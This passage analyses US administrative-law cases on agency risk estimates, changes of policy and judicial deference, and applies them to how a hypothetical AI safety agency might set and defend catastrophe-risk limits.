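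Suppose experts' estimates of the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000,000. An agency that withdrew its limit and explained only that experts disagree would probably lose in court. It would do better to say which estimates it found more credible, what the limit would cost if the low estimates were right, and what might happen without the limit if the high ones were right. If six months of testing could narrow the range, the agency should also explain why it did not wait. An agency that tightened its limit would have to explain the same things.

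### Changing a threshold after an election

Rehnquist noted that NHTSA's change of view seemed related to the election of a president from another party. He considered this "a perfectly reasonable basis" for reassessing a rule's costs and benefits, as long as the agency stayed within the limits Congress had set. A new administration could, for example, give more weight to public resistance.

At argument, the insurers' lawyer, James Fitzpatrick, had said that a new official could not reverse a rule merely by taking a different view of the same facts, but had to give a rational basis. Lee answered that Adams had taken a different view of the same facts when he reversed Coleman. The comparison was fair, though Adams had also given reasons, and a court had reviewed them.

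The Supreme Court returned to the problem in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009). The Federal Communications Commission had long tolerated a single swear word on live television. In 2004 it changed its policy, and later found that Fox had broken the indecency rules when Cher and Nicole Richie swore at awards shows. An appeals court thought the Commission had not justified the change. The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four.

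Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that an agency must show that it knows it is changing its policy and give good reasons for the new one. It does not have to convince a court that the new policy is better than the old. It needs a more detailed explanation when the new policy rests on factual findings that contradict the earlier ones, or when people have seriously relied on the old policy. Scalia also distinguished evidence that an agency could readily obtain from evidence that no one could get, so the Commission did not need a controlled study of how swearing on television affects children.

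Suppose an AI agency has set a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year, and after an election its new leaders want to raise it to 1 in 10,000. They might accept the old estimates of risk but put more weight on the benefits of releasing models sooner. If the statute lets them consider those benefits, *Fox* makes the change fairly easy. They must acknowledge that they are allowing ten times as much risk and explain why they think it is worthwhile.

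After an election, an agency's new leaders can decide to accept more risk, but they would have a harder time defending a claim that the models were safer than the previous leaders had found. Say the old rule relied on tests in which attackers defeated a model's safeguards in 1 of every 50 attempts, and the new leaders put the figure at 1 in 500. They would need to point to new tests or to a flaw in the old ones, because the election did not change how often the safeguards fail.

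The same rules apply to an administration that wants to tighten the limit from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. A developer that had spent $1 billion training a model under the old limit could argue that it had relied on that limit. The agency would have to take that cost into account, perhaps by allowing time to comply, but it would not have to keep the old limit. But it should be careful about penalizing conduct that predates the change. In 2012 the Supreme Court set aside the Commission's findings against Fox because the broadcaster lacked fair notice of the new policy.

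### The seatbelt rule after the case

The Court sent the repeal back to NHTSA without ordering it to restore the rule. The Department of Transportation's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard; Occupant Crash Protection* (1984) notes that the department could have repealed the requirement again after further consideration. Instead, the department suspended the requirement for a year and received more than 7,800 comments after asking for views on a long list of alternatives, including airbags only and a ban on detachable belts.

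In 1981 NHTSA said it could not predict belt use. It was still unsure in its *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1984), but it calculated what would happen at different levels of use.

| Device | Assumed belt use | Lives saved per year | Added cost per car, including fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic belts | 20 percent | 520 to 980 | $51 |
| Automatic belts | 70 percent | 5,030 to 7,510 | $51 |
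| Airbags in all front seats | No lap belts | 3,780 to 8,630 | $364 |

Automatic belts would pay for themselves in lower insurance premiums once use reached between 32 and 44 percent, but airbags never would. This comparison left out lost productivity and victims' suffering.

Secretary Elizabeth Dole announced the new rule in July 1984 in *Statement by Secretary of Transportation Elizabeth Hanford Dole* (Dole, 1984). It required automatic protection in 10 percent of new cars starting in September 1986, rising to all new cars three years later. Carmakers could choose the device, but during the phase-in a car that protected the driver by some means other than automatic belts, such as an airbag, would count as one and a half cars. The requirement would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed seatbelt laws by April 1989.

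New York sued because the rule did not require airbags or nondetachable belts. The Justice Department's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition* (1987) sets out Dole's reasons for rejecting both. Airbags would add $320 to the price of a car and cost $800 to replace, many people distrusted them, and they posed problems in small cars and for children out of position. Surveys suggested that 10 to 20 percent of people might cut nondetachable belts, which would leave later owners of the car unprotected too. Dole also now expected people to use detachable automatic belts more than ordinary ones, and quoted the Supreme Court's reasoning about occasional users.

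The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule in 1986. The Department had again declined to require airbags, but this time it had given its reasons. In an opinion by Judge Kenneth Starr, the court found the challenge to the rule's lapse clause premature and rejected New York's other arguments. One judge dissented in part.

Later events did not follow the forecasts closely. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (1997) reports that belt use rose from 14 percent in 1984 to 68 percent, mainly because 49 states passed seatbelt laws. Congress required airbags in 1991. By the end of 1996, airbags had saved over 1,700 people but killed 35 young children and 20 adults, mostly in low-speed crashes. In its 1984 analysis, the agency had recognized the danger to children, expected it to affect few of them, and described designs that could reduce it, such as airbags that inflate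 less forcefully in slower crashes. The 1984 rule did not require those designs. A court can check that an agency considered such a danger, but that does not make the agency's forecast correct.

### How secure the test is now

Pierce, a professor of administrative law, assesses the doctrine in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (2026). The Supreme Court still uses the doctrine. *Loper Bright* treated checking that agencies engage in reasoned decision-making as part of a court's job, and in 2025 the Court unanimously applied an agency's duty to explain a change of position in a case about e-cigarettes.

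Pierce nevertheless thinks the Court could make a good case for overruling *State Farm*. The Administrative Procedure Act does not define "arbitrary and capricious", and six of the current justices emphasize the text of statutes. When Congress passed the Act in 1946, the Supreme Court had last applied that test in 1935, and far more leniently. It upheld an agency's action because the agency's lawyer could suggest a plausible justification, without requiring findings or evidence. Under that approach, NHTSA's lawyers could probably have saved the 1981 repeal with the arguments about airbags that White refused to consider.

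Pierce hopes the Court will keep the stronger test. Presidents of opposite parties now try to reverse each other's policies almost completely, and a duty to support each change with reasons and evidence restricts how far the rules swing. For a company planning several years of AI development, that stability could matter as much as the level of the risk limit.

The Court's recent decisions make an outright reversal look unlikely for now. Presidents can also avoid the test by acting themselves. Pierce cites a count of 137 statutes that let the president act directly, and the Supreme Court has held that the Administrative Procedure Act does not apply to the president. If one of those statutes allowed a president to set an AI risk threshold by order, a court might never ask for the evidence behind the number.

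## Making assumptions where science is uncertain: Baltimore Gas v. NRDC

No test will show whether a burial site can hold nuclear waste for 250,000 years, yet the agency that licenses reactors had to assume something about it. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld its assumption in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC* in June 1983, 18 days before it decided *State Farm*, where the agency could have learned more about how drivers use seatbelts. *Baltimore Gas* is still the decision agencies cite when they want judges to defer to their science.

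### One line in a table

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major action before they take it, but not to choose the least harmful option. Licensing a reactor is a major action, and its effects include those of producing the uranium fuel and disposing of the waste. These fuel and waste effects are much the same for every reactor, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its predecessor calculated them once and listed them in Table S-3. Licensing boards then had to use the table for each plant.

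The table covered a year's operation of a typical 1,000-megawatt reactor. Supplying that reactor and handling its waste would permanently occupy 13 acres, use about 11.4 billion gallons of water and put 4,400 metric tons of sulfur oxides into the air. It would also leave about 11 million curies of long-lived and highly radioactive waste. Beside that figure, the Commission noted only that the waste would be buried at a federal repository. It assumed that nothing would escape from the sealed repository. This became known as the zero-release assumption.

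No such repository existed, but the Commission had in mind one in a layer of salt several hundred meters underground. When it issued the final table in 1979, it admitted that water might get in, dissolve the waste and carry it out. It called the evidence that the country would find a suitable site "tentative but favorable". But it refused to show this uncertainty in the table or to let licensing boards consider it. The boards dealt with fuel only as a side issue, and the Commission saw no advantage in having them weigh the same uncertainty again for every plant.

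### The appeals court's objection

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, and New York State challenged the table. The D.C. Circuit ruled against the Commission again in 1982, after *Vermont Yankee* sent the dispute back to it. McChesney explains in *Vermont Yankee Revisited* (1983) that Judge Bazelon read the zero-release assumption in two ways. If it was a finding of fact, it was plainly wrong, because the Commission itself accepted studies showing substantial uncertainty.

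The assumption might instead have been a division of work, with the Commission considering the waste so that the boards did not have to. Bazelon did not object to this in principle. But the Commission still had to make sure that the risk could affect a decision somewhere, and it could not if it was entered as zero. For example, a plant whose benefits exceeded its listed costs by $10 million would pass the comparison even if the risk from its waste, properly counted, added $12 million in costs.

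Judge Wilkey dissented, accusing his colleagues of making the court a "high public protector" against the evils of the nuclear age. He thought the Commission had disclosed the uncertainties and reasonably concluded that the odds favored zero release.

### The Supreme Court's reasons

The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed with Bazelon that an agency must weigh every significant environmental risk in its decision. But she thought the Commission had done this when it wrote the table, by considering the risk for all plants together and deciding that the uncertainty was too small to change the result for any one of them. The remaining question was whether that decision was arbitrary. It helped the Commission that no one seriously disputed its view of the odds, although everyone accepted that the harm could be significant if the Commission was wrong.

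O'Connor first pointed out that the assumption had a limited purpose, since the Commission was not choosing a disposal method or a site. A separate "waste confidence" proceeding would examine whether the country could dispose of its waste safely, and Congress had just set a schedule for finding sites. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky, who criticized the whole table, still found it "virtually inconceivable" that its figures would decide whether a plant got a licence. He wanted the Commission to ask openly whether it should license any reactors before it had solved the waste problem.

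An agency can use this argument only if the assumption plays a small part in its decision. If an agency capped the yearly probability of an AI catastrophe, its estimate of that probability would be the main basis for the cap.

The second reason was that other figures in the table were deliberately cautious. The Commission assumed that the fuel's containers would corrode before the repository closed and that all the radioactive gases would escape during the 6 to 20 years it stayed open. It also overstated how much fuel a reactor consumed and understated how well filters worked. O'Connor did not think it unreasonable to offset an optimistic assumption about one release with pessimistic assumptions about another.

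Agencies can copy this method, but their cautious figures have to be high enough to offset the risks that their optimistic assumptions leave out. An AI regulator might assume that nobody will steal a licensed model's weights, and compensate by doubling its estimate of the yearly chance that a customer will use the model in a mass attack, from 5 to 10 in a million. The extra 5 in a million covers the danger from theft only if theft adds no more than that. If theft adds 50 in a million, the regulator's total is far too low.

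The Court also gave heavy weight to the Commission's disclosure. Its published statement described how water might enter the repository, for example after a meteor strike, movement along a geological fault or digging by people. Staff studies estimated that a meteor large enough to damage the repository would hit a given square kilometer once in 50 trillion years, and that a fault would cut through one possible site in New Mexico once in 25 billion years. The staff also modeled how contaminated water would flow if the repository failed, and judged the consequences insignificant.

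The record held more than 2,000 pages of testimony and hearings, but O'Connor thought it far more important that the statement showed the Commission had absorbed this material. Of her reasons, this is the easiest for another agency to copy, because it depends mostly on the agency's own work.

O'Connor's last reason was deference, because the Commission was making predictions "within its area of special expertise, at the frontiers of science". She wrote that a court reviewing such a determination, rather than a simple finding of fact, must generally be "at its most deferential". An agency can't earn this deference by explaining itself better if the question isn't scientific or lies outside its expertise. A new AI office with few technical staff might have trouble claiming as much deference as the Commission received.

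McChesney found the result troubling because the Commission had addressed very large uncertainties only briefly. But she thought the Court could hardly have ruled otherwise without taking over the agency's decision. NEPA does not specify how much weight an uncertain harm deserves. She suggested that a rewritten statute might require agencies to consider uncertainty in proportion to the size of the danger.

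### When a low probability is not enough

In the separate proceeding on waste, the Commission predicted in 1984 that a repository would open between 2007 and 2009, and in 1990 it moved the date to 2025. By 2010 the Department of Energy had abandoned 20 years of work on a site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The Commission then replaced the date with a finding that a repository would be available "when necessary". It also decided that spent fuel could stay safely at a plant for 60 years after the plant's licence expired, double its earlier figure.

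Four states, an Indian community and several environmental groups challenged these findings, and the D.C. Circuit canceled them in *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Sentelle, 2012). The Commission had not examined what would happen if the country never built a repository and the fuel stayed at the plants permanently. It argued that Table S-3 already covered the fuel's effects. But the table was based on the assumption that a repository would exist, so it could not show the effects of failing to build one.

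The Commission had also studied leaks from the pools of water where plants keep most spent fuel. It found that past leaks had done negligible harm to health in the near term and concluded that later ones would pose no significant threat. Sentelle objected that the earlier leaks might have been harmless because of where they happened, or through "sheer luck". He reasoned that the Commission had to look ahead to the extra 30 years, and that simply relying on its inspectors amounted to saying that pools would not leak because the Commission was "on duty".

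Fuel in a pool can catch fire if it is exposed to air. The Commission studied the probability of such a fire at length and found it very low, but it did not examine how much damage a fire would do. The court held that an agency must examine both the probability and the damage unless the event is so "remote and speculative" that its probability is effectively zero.

The reason is partly arithmetic. Suppose two kinds of accident each have a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000. One would kill 10 people, which averages 0.0001 deaths a year, and the other would kill 10 million, which averages 100 deaths a year. An agency that looked only at the probability would treat them alike.

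The court did not say what number counts as effectively zero. The staff's figure for a meteor would presumably qualify. A yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 is 500 million times higher, so an AI agency could not cite that chance to avoid estimating the deaths. The agency could still weigh probability and harm together and conclude that the overall risk was insignificant, and Sentelle said that such a judgment would deserve considerable deference. In *Baltimore Gas* the staff had estimated both the odds of a failure and its consequences. That helps explain why the Commission won in 1983 and lost in 2012, although both courts said they were applying the most deferential form of review.

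The Commission then prepared a full environmental impact statement, which the D.C. Circuit upheld in *State of New York v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2016), in an opinion by the same judge. This time the Commission had studied what would happen without a repository. It described the likelihood of that outcome in words, and the court accepted this because the challengers offered no better way to assess it. An AI agency could also describe likelihoods in words in a background study, but if its rule limits a probability, it needs a numerical estimate to compare with the limit.

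The Commission also assumed that people would guard and maintain the waste forever, moving it to new casks every 100 years. It acknowledged that the effects would be "catastrophic" if they stopped, but it considered that possibility "remote", partly because storage sites are highly visible and a government would be unlikely to abandon them. The court found the assumption reasonable in a single paragraph, which was generous given that the waste stays radioactive for thousands of years.

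### Predicting with little data

The Commission had staff studies to rely on, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had very little data when it relaxed its limits on media ownership in 2017. Opponents feared that women and minorities would own fewer stations as a result. The FCC asked for comments on the question, received few, and predicted that the effect would be minimal.

A federal appeals court in Philadelphia had been sending the FCC's ownership rules back to the agency since the early 2000s. It now told the FCC to establish the effect through new empirical research or "an in-depth theoretical analysis", according to The Regulatory Review's *Returning to Agency Deference in Communications Law* (2021).

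The Supreme Court reversed unanimously in *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021). Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that agencies often lack perfect data and have no general duty to commission their own studies. The FCC could rely on the data it had and on the absence of evidence against its prediction. WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Holding Emphasizes Importance of Building an Administrative Record Before an Agency* (2021) concludes that those who want to influence an agency must ordinarily supply the data.

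*State Farm* still requires an agency to justify acting without first looking for more evidence. The FCC had repeatedly asked for evidence. An AI agency could likewise ask for test results and incident reports, record what it received and explain its prediction. But it should be careful about treating silence as evidence, because AI developers would have little reason to volunteer tests in which their safeguards failed, whereas the FCC's opponents had good reason to send in figures that contradicted it. If an agency loosened its limit because nobody had sent such tests, a court might well be less forgiving than the Supreme Court was with the FCC.

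### Environmental review after Seven County

Kavanaugh took deference further in the Utah railway case. The 88-mile line would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new railways, had produced an environmental study of more than 3,600 pages. The Board noted in the study that the line could lead to more oil drilling in Utah and more refining on the Gulf Coast, but it did not fully analyze those effects. The D.C. Circuit canceled the Board's approval in 2023, partly for that reason.

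The Supreme Court reversed. Kavanaugh (2025) wrote for five justices in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that NEPA required the Board to study the railway, not separate oil projects it had no power to regulate. Courts must give "substantial deference" to an agency's choices about what to study and in how much detail. A deficient study does not necessarily invalidate the approval unless there is reason to believe a better one might have changed the agency's decision. In a new case like the one about pool fires, challengers would probably have to argue that studying the consequences could have led the Commission to decide differently.

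Three other justices reached the same result without the extra deference, reasoning that the Board could not lawfully consider the effects of the drilling and refining when it decided whether to approve the line. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) therefore reads the decision narrowly. The majority said the question was "not close", so the case did not test how far deference goes.

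Columbia also ties the strong deference to NEPA's purely procedural role. If a different statute requires the agency to consider a danger in its decision, ordinary arbitrary and capricious review should apply. On that reading, *Seven County* would be of limited help to an AI agency working under a safety statute. A court could still set aside the agency's risk limit because the agency had ignored how many people a catastrophe would kill, which is surely an important aspect of the problem.

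Lazarus (2025) is more critical, arguing in *Repealing Environmental Laws Magna Carta* that the justices undercut NEPA's purpose with their own version of "common sense". Judges have noticed the change of tone. In a later case about a gas turbine, Walker (2025) began the D.C. Circuit's opinion by quoting the word "Deference", *Seven County*'s summary of judicial review under NEPA.

### Value choices presented as science

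*Seven County* also strengthened O'Connor's remark about the frontiers of science. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Seven County v. Eagle County* notes that the Court cited *Baltimore Gas* for "black-letter administrative law". O'Connor was discussing predictions, but Kavanaugh applied the same deference to an agency's decisions about what is "significant or feasible", and whether a harm is significant depends partly on values. Elliott (2021) had already complained that courts had turned a passing remark into a doctrine, and suspected that judges sometimes like doctrines that spare them hard work.

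The best-known criticism is law professor Wendy Wagner's 1995 account of a "science charade". She argued that agencies, knowing that judges defer to science, present decisions about how much risk to accept as if they followed from the evidence alone. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Professor Aaron Nielson on the Dangers of a Post-Chevron "Science Charade"* (2026) relays Nielson's warning that the end of *Chevron* deference makes this more tempting, because courts still defer to agencies on science. Nielson accepts that hard look review may limit the practice.

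In *Super Deference, the Science Obsession, and Judicial Review as Translation of Agency Science*, Meazell proposed that judges work through an agency's science until they can explain it to other non-scientists. An agency would then find it harder to hide a policy choice in technical language. Yellin had already argued in 1983, using the nuclear waste litigation as an example, that special deference did not encourage agencies to reason well.

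O'Connor's opinion gives these critics some support. She justified deference by treating the zero-release assumption as a "scientific determination", but two pages later she called it "a policy judgment". Science could support the view that a leak was unlikely, but the Commission's decision to write zero instead of a small number was a choice about how to run its licensing system.

Adrian Vermeule, a law professor at Harvard, argues in *Law's Abnegation* (which Bernick reviewed in *Lions Under the Bureaucracy*) that courts should defer to agencies because some choices under uncertainty have no further justification. An agency may have good reason to decide now but no good reason to prefer one assumption to another.

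For example, two models of AI misuse might fit the few known incidents equally well, but one puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and the other at 1 in 1,000,000. The agency uses the higher figure because it would rather be too strict than too lax. If a judge asks why, it can answer that nobody can undo a catastrophe. If the judge then asks why that matters more than the benefits people would lose under a strict limit, the agency may have no further reason to give. An agency that chose the lower figure or refused to choose would eventually run out of reasons too, so a judge who kept asking would have to reject all three approaches.

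Vermeule is right that reasons can run out, but Wagner's complaint is about agencies that pretend they have not. The agency in the example could say that the evidence favored neither model and that it chose the higher figure out of caution. A court should accept that explanation if the statute allows caution. But under *Fox*, new leaders can drop a policy of caution more easily than a finding of fact, so an agency that wants its limit to survive the next election has another reason to present its caution as a scientific finding.

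## Defending the risk model and the level chosen

An agency that separates its scientific findings from its caution must still defend both in court, by showing that its risk estimate is sound and explaining why it set the limit where it did. Challengers often focus mostly on the estimate, because courts rarely uphold a limit if they reject the estimate behind it.

### How courts review a model

McGarity and Wagner (2003), in *Legal Aspects of the Regulatory Use of Environmental Modeling*, studied 30 years of lawsuits over the EPA's models. They describe a model as data plus the assumptions that turn the data into a prediction. For example, an estimate of cancers caused by a factory's smoke needs measurements of the smoke and an assumption about how risk rises with exposure. When good data are scarce, agencies fill the gap with theory or policy, such as preferring the more cautious of two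 assumptions. Challengers can dispute the data, the assumptions, or the use of the model in that setting.

Judges accept that every model simplifies, and they do not expect perfect data. The D.C. Circuit rejects an agency's model only if it bears "no rational relationship" to what it is meant to represent. The EPA failed even this lenient test in 1994, when the court overturned its decision to class MDI, a chemical used to make foam, as a high-risk pollutant. The agency had used a model for gases to predict how MDI would spread, without explaining why the model would work for a chemical that is solid at ordinary temperatures.

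### Formaldehyde and the 240 rats

The Consumer Product Safety Commission banned urea-formaldehyde foam insulation from homes and schools in April 1982, after a six-year investigation. Installers pumped the foam into walls, where it gave off formaldehyde gas. The Commission found unreasonable risks of cancer and of irritation to the eyes, nose and throat, and conceded in court that the ban needed both findings.

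The Fifth Circuit's *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983), decided by the federal appeals court in New Orleans, describes how the Commission estimated the cancer risk:

- **Exposure.** Measurements from 1,164 insulated homes gave an average of 0.08 parts per million of formaldehyde over the first nine years. The average in 103 homes without the foam was 0.03.
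- **Hazard.** In an industry laboratory, 240 rats breathed an average of 14.3 parts per million for six hours a day, five days a week. After two years, 103 of them had nasal cancer.
- **The link between them.** A computer model called Global 79 extrapolated from the rats to people. It assumed that risk at low doses is proportional to the dose, and the Commission assumed that a given concentration affects rats and people alike.

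The model produced a range instead of a single best estimate. Someone who spent 16 hours a day in an insulated home for nine years would face an added cancer risk of between 0 and 51 in a million.

The court's best objection was that the Commission wanted to know the risk in an average insulated home, but 827 of the 1,164 homes in its data belonged to people who had complained about the foam. The Commission did not explain why it relied on these homes, or why it had not measured a random sample before banning the product. A Canadian study suggests how much the choice of homes could matter. Formaldehyde averaged 0.054 parts per million in insulated homes whose owners had made inquiries, 0.040 in randomly chosen insulated homes and 0.034 in homes without the foam. The foam therefore seemed to add 0.020 parts per million in the first group but only 0.006 in the random one. The Commission fairly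 criticized that study for ignoring how long ago the foam had been installed, but it had no random sample of its own.

The Commission also had laboratory tests of nine wall panels, which gave an upper risk of 37 in a million. Before the tests, the panels had spent 9 to 12 months under black plastic in an open carport. The Commission said these conditions were no worse than those in a house without heating or air conditioning. The court replied that such a house is not an average home either, and that agreement between two unsuitable sets of data does not validate either one.

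The court's criticism of the rat study was less convincing. It thought 240 animals too few for a precise estimate, because 20 more or fewer cancers would have changed the result drastically. But if the true cancer rate was about 43 percent, chance would shift the count by 20 or more only about 1 time in 100. In a simple proportional calculation, 20 fewer cancers would have lowered the estimate by about a fifth. The bigger problem was that the rats breathed about 180 times as much formaldehyde as people in insulated homes. Rats given lower doses, 2.0 or 5.6 parts per million, did not develop a statistically significant number of cancers. The estimate for people therefore depended heavily on the assumption that risk falls in proportion to dose, which the court called controversial in a footnote but did not rule on.

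The industry pointed to eleven studies of workers exposed to formaldehyde, about 10,000 people in all, in which researchers had found no significant increase in cancer. The court agreed with the Commission that these studies did not prove the foam safe. At a risk of 51 in a million, only about half an extra case of cancer would be expected among 10,000 people.

The Fifth Circuit concluded that "[t]o make precise estimates, precise data are required." It also complained that an estimate of "up to" 51 in a million gave it nothing to review. An agency can reduce both problems by publishing a central estimate and a range, and explaining what would raise or lower the estimate.

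The court rejected the finding on irritation because the Commission had not estimated how likely irritation was at the levels found in homes. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences had said that somewhat less than 20 percent of healthy adults might react at 0.25 parts per million, about three times the average level in the insulated homes. The committee had not said how severe the reactions would be. The court thought the figure was worth "exactly nothing" for the Commission's purposes.

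The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) asked for a rehearing, alleging significant factual and legal errors, but the ban stayed canceled. In 2004 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified formaldehyde as a cause of cancer in humans. IARC's former director had told the CPSC in 1982 that exact estimates from a single experiment were "silly". He could have been right about the estimate even though formaldehyde causes cancer.

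### Radium, uranium and the atomic bomb survivors

Twenty years later the EPA won a case in the D.C. Circuit, *City of Waukesha v. EPA* (2003), with data that also came from an unusual group of people. A Wisconsin city and several trade associations had challenged the agency's limits on radioactive substances in drinking water. In 1991 the EPA had proposed loosening its radium limit from 5 picocuries per liter, a measure of radioactivity, to 20. In 2000 it kept the limit at 5 after a newer model produced a higher risk estimate. The statute required the agency to use the "best available, peer-reviewed science".

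The challengers preferred data on workers who painted watch dials in the early 20th century and swallowed radium, the substance at issue, when they shaped their brushes with their mouths. The EPA used these data for some adjustments but relied mainly on data from survivors of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, most of whose exposure came from outside the body. It explained that nobody knew how much radium the painters had swallowed and that there were few of them at any given level of exposure. The survivors were a large group with fairly well-known doses, a good comparison group and decades of medical follow-up. The challengers conceded that these observations might be accurate.

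The choice of data affected the assumed relationship between dose and risk. In the painters' data, risk appeared to rise with the square of the dose, so one-tenth of the dose would carry one-hundredth of the risk, and the small amounts in drinking water would be almost harmless. The EPA assumed a straight line, so that one-tenth of the dose carries one-tenth of the risk. It argued that too few painters had received low doses for any risk to show, which gave "the illusion of a threshold". It also cited the pattern of most cancers among the bomb survivors, laboratory evidence that a single track of radiation can damage DNA, and the use of a straight line by several expert bodies. The court upheld the EPA's choice.

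The evidence on uranium was thinner. A federal health agency's review of the research had found no evidence linking swallowed uranium to cancer in people. The EPA answered that uranium emits the same kind of radiation as substances known to cause cancer, and that natural uranium's effect might be too small for studies to detect. The D.C. Circuit accepted this, noting that a failure to find cancers did not rule them out. That was generous to the EPA, because an agency could make the same argument about any risk too small to measure. The argument succeeded here because the EPA could explain how uranium might cause the harm.

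### Ethylene oxide and a model 3,000 times lower

The D.C. Circuit's *Huntsman Petrochemical LLC v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024) involved a much larger disagreement between models, over the cancer risk from ethylene oxide, a gas used to make antifreeze and plastics. The EPA had spent 18 years assessing that risk, with two rounds of public comment and reviews by its Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts. It concluded that the people most exposed to emissions from certain chemical plants faced a lifetime cancer risk four times what it generally considers acceptable, and it tightened the limits. A model from Texas's environmental agency put the gas's risk about 3,000 times lower.

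The EPA used a federal study of about 17,000 workers who sterilized equipment with the gas. It tried several curves relating the workers' cancers to their exposure and compared them by statistical measures of fit. It also compared how well each curve matched the data at low exposures, because neighbors of a plant breathe far less of the gas than the workers did. The EPA chose a curve made of two straight lines, steep at low exposures and flatter at high ones, while Texas used a single shallow line.

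The manufacturers raised many objections, and the EPA had an answer to each:

| Objection | The EPA's answer |
|---|---|
| Few direct measurements of exposure existed before 1978, though the study went back to 1938. | Researchers could estimate earlier exposures from plant records, and the Science Advisory Board considered this the most appropriate data set. |
| The EPA picked its curve by "eyeballing" a graph. | It also used two statistical measures, and the Board had supported a visual check. |
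| The EPA miscounted the parameters in its curve, which made the fit look better. | Its count was correct, and the other count would have led to the same choice. |
| Studies of smokers, who inhale the gas, showed no link to lymphoid cancers. | Smoke contains many other carcinogens, and the studies measured exposure with a blood marker that nobody had validated at low levels. |
| The EPA's curve predicted more deaths than had occurred among the workers. | Texas had not fully allowed for the fact that workers are healthier than the general population. |

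The last dispute shows how a small adjustment can change the estimate of deaths caused by the gas. Texas assumed that workers' death rates would be 15 to 16 percent below the general population's even without the gas, while the EPA thought the data supported 22 to 28 percent. Suppose 90 workers died, compared with 100 deaths expected in a similar group from the general population. The gas would have caused 5 or 6 of the workers' deaths under Texas's assumption and 12 to 18 under the EPA's.

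Judge Bradley Garcia wrote that the court gives the EPA an "extreme degree of deference" on scientific data within its expertise, especially statistics. He acknowledged that the Texas model might have advantages, but the EPA had explained why it did not fit the workers' data. The manufacturers could not name any objection from the rulemaking that the EPA had ignored. The decision came less than seven weeks after *Loper Bright*. Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Makes Clear Loper Bright Did Not End Deference to Agency* (2024) calls the decision a vivid illustration that courts still defer to agencies on facts.

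In March 2026 the EPA proposed to reconsider its 2024 limits on ethylene oxide from sterilization plants, which are in a separate rule from the one at issue in *Huntsman*. Earthjustice's *Comments of Public Health and Environmental Organizations* (2026) argues that the change would be unlawful and arbitrary. If the EPA adopts a much lower estimate of the gas's risk, it will have to explain under *Fox* what was wrong with the estimate it defended in *Huntsman*.

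The formaldehyde ban faced a stricter standard than the EPA's rules, since Congress had prescribed the substantial evidence test for it. But the Commission would have struggled under either test, because it could not answer the objection to its data from complaint homes. The EPA's estimates had gaps too, since the bomb survivors in its data had not drunk radium and its exposure figures for the sterilization workers were partly reconstructed. But in both cases the EPA had explained before the lawsuit why its data were still better than the alternatives.

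### Deciding what risk is acceptable

Even with a sound estimate of a risk, an agency must still decide how much of that risk to allow. The leading case is the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1987), about vinyl chloride, a cancer-causing gas used to make plastics. At the time, the Clean Air Act required the EPA to set emission limits that gave the public an "ample margin of safety", but scientists knew of no harmless level of vinyl chloride.

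The EPA estimated in 1976 that uncontrolled plants caused between less than 1 and 20 cancers a year among the 4.6 million people living around them. It required the best available control technology, which would cut emissions by 95 percent and, at the upper estimate, leave about one cancer a year. It proposed stricter limits in 1977 after an environmental group sued, then withdrew them in 1985 because no technology could reliably cut emissions further.

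The Natural Resources Defense Council argued that, without a known safe level, the only lawful limit was zero. The EPA argued that it could set the limit at the lowest level technology could achieve if going further would cost grossly more than it was worth. Judge Robert Bork, writing for the full court, rejected both positions. At oral argument the EPA's lawyer had accepted that the agency could set a limit of 99 parts per million for a pollutant known to cause harm at 100, if 99 was the lowest feasible level. Bork thought this showed that the EPA had answered a question about technology instead of the question about health that Congress had asked.

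He said the EPA must first decide what level is safe, looking only at health. A level is "safe" if its risk is "acceptable" in the world in which we live. Some risk can remain, since people drive cars and breathe city air without considering those activities unsafe. The EPA may then set the limit lower still to allow for what scientists don't know, and at that point it can consider cost and technology.

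The court did not say what level of risk was acceptable or how much support the EPA would need for the level it chose. One cancer a year among 4.6 million people is a small average risk, though people closest to the plants would have faced more. The EPA might have been able to defend this risk as acceptable, but it had never called the risk safe.

*"Acceptable" Risk for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (Marchant and Danzeisen, 1989) reports that the ruling led the EPA to attempt an explicit definition of acceptable risk for the first time. The agency proposed four approaches and applied them first to benzene (Travis, 1988). In 1989 it settled on a general guide that it would ordinarily accept a lifetime cancer risk of no more than about 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person. The risk from the ethylene oxide emissions exceeded this level fourfold.

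### Choosing a point without a bright line

Even an agency with a clear idea of acceptable risk has to pick a number, and a slightly different one would usually work as well. Courts accept this. If they demanded proof that a limit of 30 was right and 29 was wrong, no agency could regulate a risk that rises gradually. But they expect the agency to explain why its number lies in the range it does.

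The EPA, for example, analyzed the costs and benefits of limiting uranium to 20, 40 or 80 micrograms per liter, then chose 30. It had concluded that 20 was feasible and would protect people's kidneys, but it went no lower than 30 because that limit offered nearly the same health benefits at a much lower cost. It went no higher because the danger to kidneys increased substantially above 30.

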